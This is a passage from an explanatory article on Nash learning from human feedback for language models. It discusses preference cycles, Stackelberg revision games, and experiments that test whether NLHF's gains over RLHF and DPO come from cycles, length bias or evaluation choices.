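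They describe the preference model as non-transitive because MPO beat Nash-MD directly, although Nash-MD did slightly better against the reference model. This slightly violates strong stochastic transitivity, but it isn't a Condorcet cycle, because the majorities among all the methods and the reference model fit a single ranking, with EGPO at the top and the reference model at the bottom.

### One policy answers and another revises

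Pásztor and colleagues propose a Stackelberg game instead, in which the players move in turn. The leader gives a response, then the follower sees it and tries to give one that people prefer. A single network can play both roles, since the follower's prompt is just the conversation so far plus a request to improve the previous answer.

Without a penalty, the leader has no reason to randomise, which suits developers who want consistent answers. The follower will pick whichever response beats the leader's by most, so the leader should choose the response whose worst defeat is smallest. In the cycle with majorities of 60%, 70% and 55%, that response is a, which loses only to c, by 55% to 45%. The follower then replies with c. But 70% of people prefer b to c, so a revision that beats the first draft isn't necessarily a better answer to give the user.

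Unlike the von Neumann winner, the leader's choice can also fall outside the Smith set. In the four-response example, a, b and c each lose to another of the three by 70% to 30%, while d loses to all three but only by 51% to 49%. The leader chooses d because its worst defeat is the narrowest.

The researchers' main argument for taking turns is that a user who dislikes an answer can ask for another. Suppose the three responses form a balanced cycle and a user wants a. Three independent draws from the von Neumann winner include a 70% of the time, whereas a leader's answer followed by two revisions always covers the whole cycle. That advantage comes from not repeating an answer, since three draws from the von Neumann winner without repeats would also cover the cycle.

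In the Qwen experiment, the leader's answers were about as good as Nash-MD-PG's, winning 50.3% of comparisons with them and 61.3% with RLOO's. The follower's revisions did better, beating Nash-MD-PG 59.4% of the time and RLOO 65.6%. The preference model favoured these revisions over the leader's original answers 60.6% of the time. When Nash-MD-PG and RLOO revised their own answers, it favoured the revisions only 49.3% and 40.3% of the time. Training a model to revise therefore seems to matter, not just the second round of generation that revising takes. This experiment can't show whether the improvement has anything to do with cycles.

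Pásztor and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with feedback from a 70-billion-parameter AI judge. They compared it with a model that other researchers had trained from the same starting point using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy directly to comparisons under the Bradley–Terry assumption.

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length | AlpacaEval win rate, uncorrected | Instruction-following accuracy |
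|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
| DPO | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |
| Stackelberg leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Stackelberg follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |

The follower is clearly ahead only on the length-corrected measure, and revision made the model worse at following checkable instructions, such as a word limit. The two training methods also used different feedback, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the game.

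### What causes the gains?

NLHF can achieve a 60% win rate over RLHF even when majority preferences contain no cycles. For the five annotators with single-peaked preferences, the von Neumann winner is a, but the usual reward model favours b. A policy that always produces a would beat one that always produces b in 60% of comparisons. NLHF would win here because it follows the majority, while RLHF follows Borda scores.

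NLHF may also win because it trains on the measure used to compare the policies. Pásztor and colleagues evaluated every policy with the kind of pairwise preference that Nash-MD-PG maximises, while RLHF maximises a score. An equilibrium policy should do well on such an evaluation by definition. Independent human judges would give better evidence of whether users notice an improvement.

Implementation also affects the results. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, their own implementation of Nash-MD beat Nash-MD-PG about 70% of the time, although both aim at the equilibrium of the same game. That difference is larger than NLHF's advantage over RLHF in either of the other studies.

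Another possible cause is that NLHF keeps generating and judging new responses as it trains. This could explain much of its advantage over methods such as DPO that use a fixed set of comparisons. It cannot explain the results against RLHF in the table above, because RLHF with reinforcement learning also samples new responses during training.

An experiment in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* comes closest to testing whether cycles matter. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three rounds, with new responses in each round. They used SPPO and a variant that replaces win rates with log-odds. For each method, the feedback came from either a Bradley–Terry model or a general preference model, in 2-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions. Only the general preference model can represent cycles.

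Most of the improvement cannot be due to cycles in the preferences. Three rounds of training with Bradley–Terry feedback, which cannot contain cycles, raised the Llama model's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 23.1% to between 40.0% and 42.6%.

Switching to the general preference model raised the uncorrected win rate in all 12 comparisons (two methods, two sizes and three rounds), by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points. But it also made the responses longer in all 12, and lowered the length-corrected win rate in 10 of them. In one case, the average length rose from 1,969 to 3,249 while the corrected win rate fell from 40.4% to 39.0%. The simplest explanation is that the general preference model encouraged longer responses, which the AI judge rated higher. Cycles may still have mattered on a few prompts, since a benchmark average would hide this.

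The general preference model was also more accurate than the Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench, which tests how well a model predicts the better response in ordinary preference pairs. With 2 billion parameters, its accuracy was 82.3% against 74.9%, and with 8 billion it was 91.9% against 90.6%. These figures use the number of dimensions that did best on the same benchmark, so they slightly overstate the general model's advantage. The advantage shrank as the models grew. A larger Bradley–Terry model is no better able to represent cycles, so the gap should not have closed so far if the data contained many of them. The general model's extra dimensions probably helped the smaller network in some other way.

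A more decisive experiment would use prompts on which enough people have ranked the same responses to confirm a cycle, and similar prompts that have a Condorcet winner. Researchers could train one policy with a reward model and another with a preference model, using the same comparisons and the same amount of fresh sampling, and tuning the penalty separately for each. If NLHF helps because it handles cycles, its advantage should appear mainly on the prompts with cycles, where it should give each response roughly as often as the von Neumann winner does. An equal advantage on both kinds of prompt would point to one of the other causes.

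Evidence from widely used products would also help. Halpern and colleagues say that "deployed NLHF" uses a penalty, but they don't name a released model trained this way. The method is at least easy to try, since TRL, a public library for training language models, includes Nash-MD-PG.
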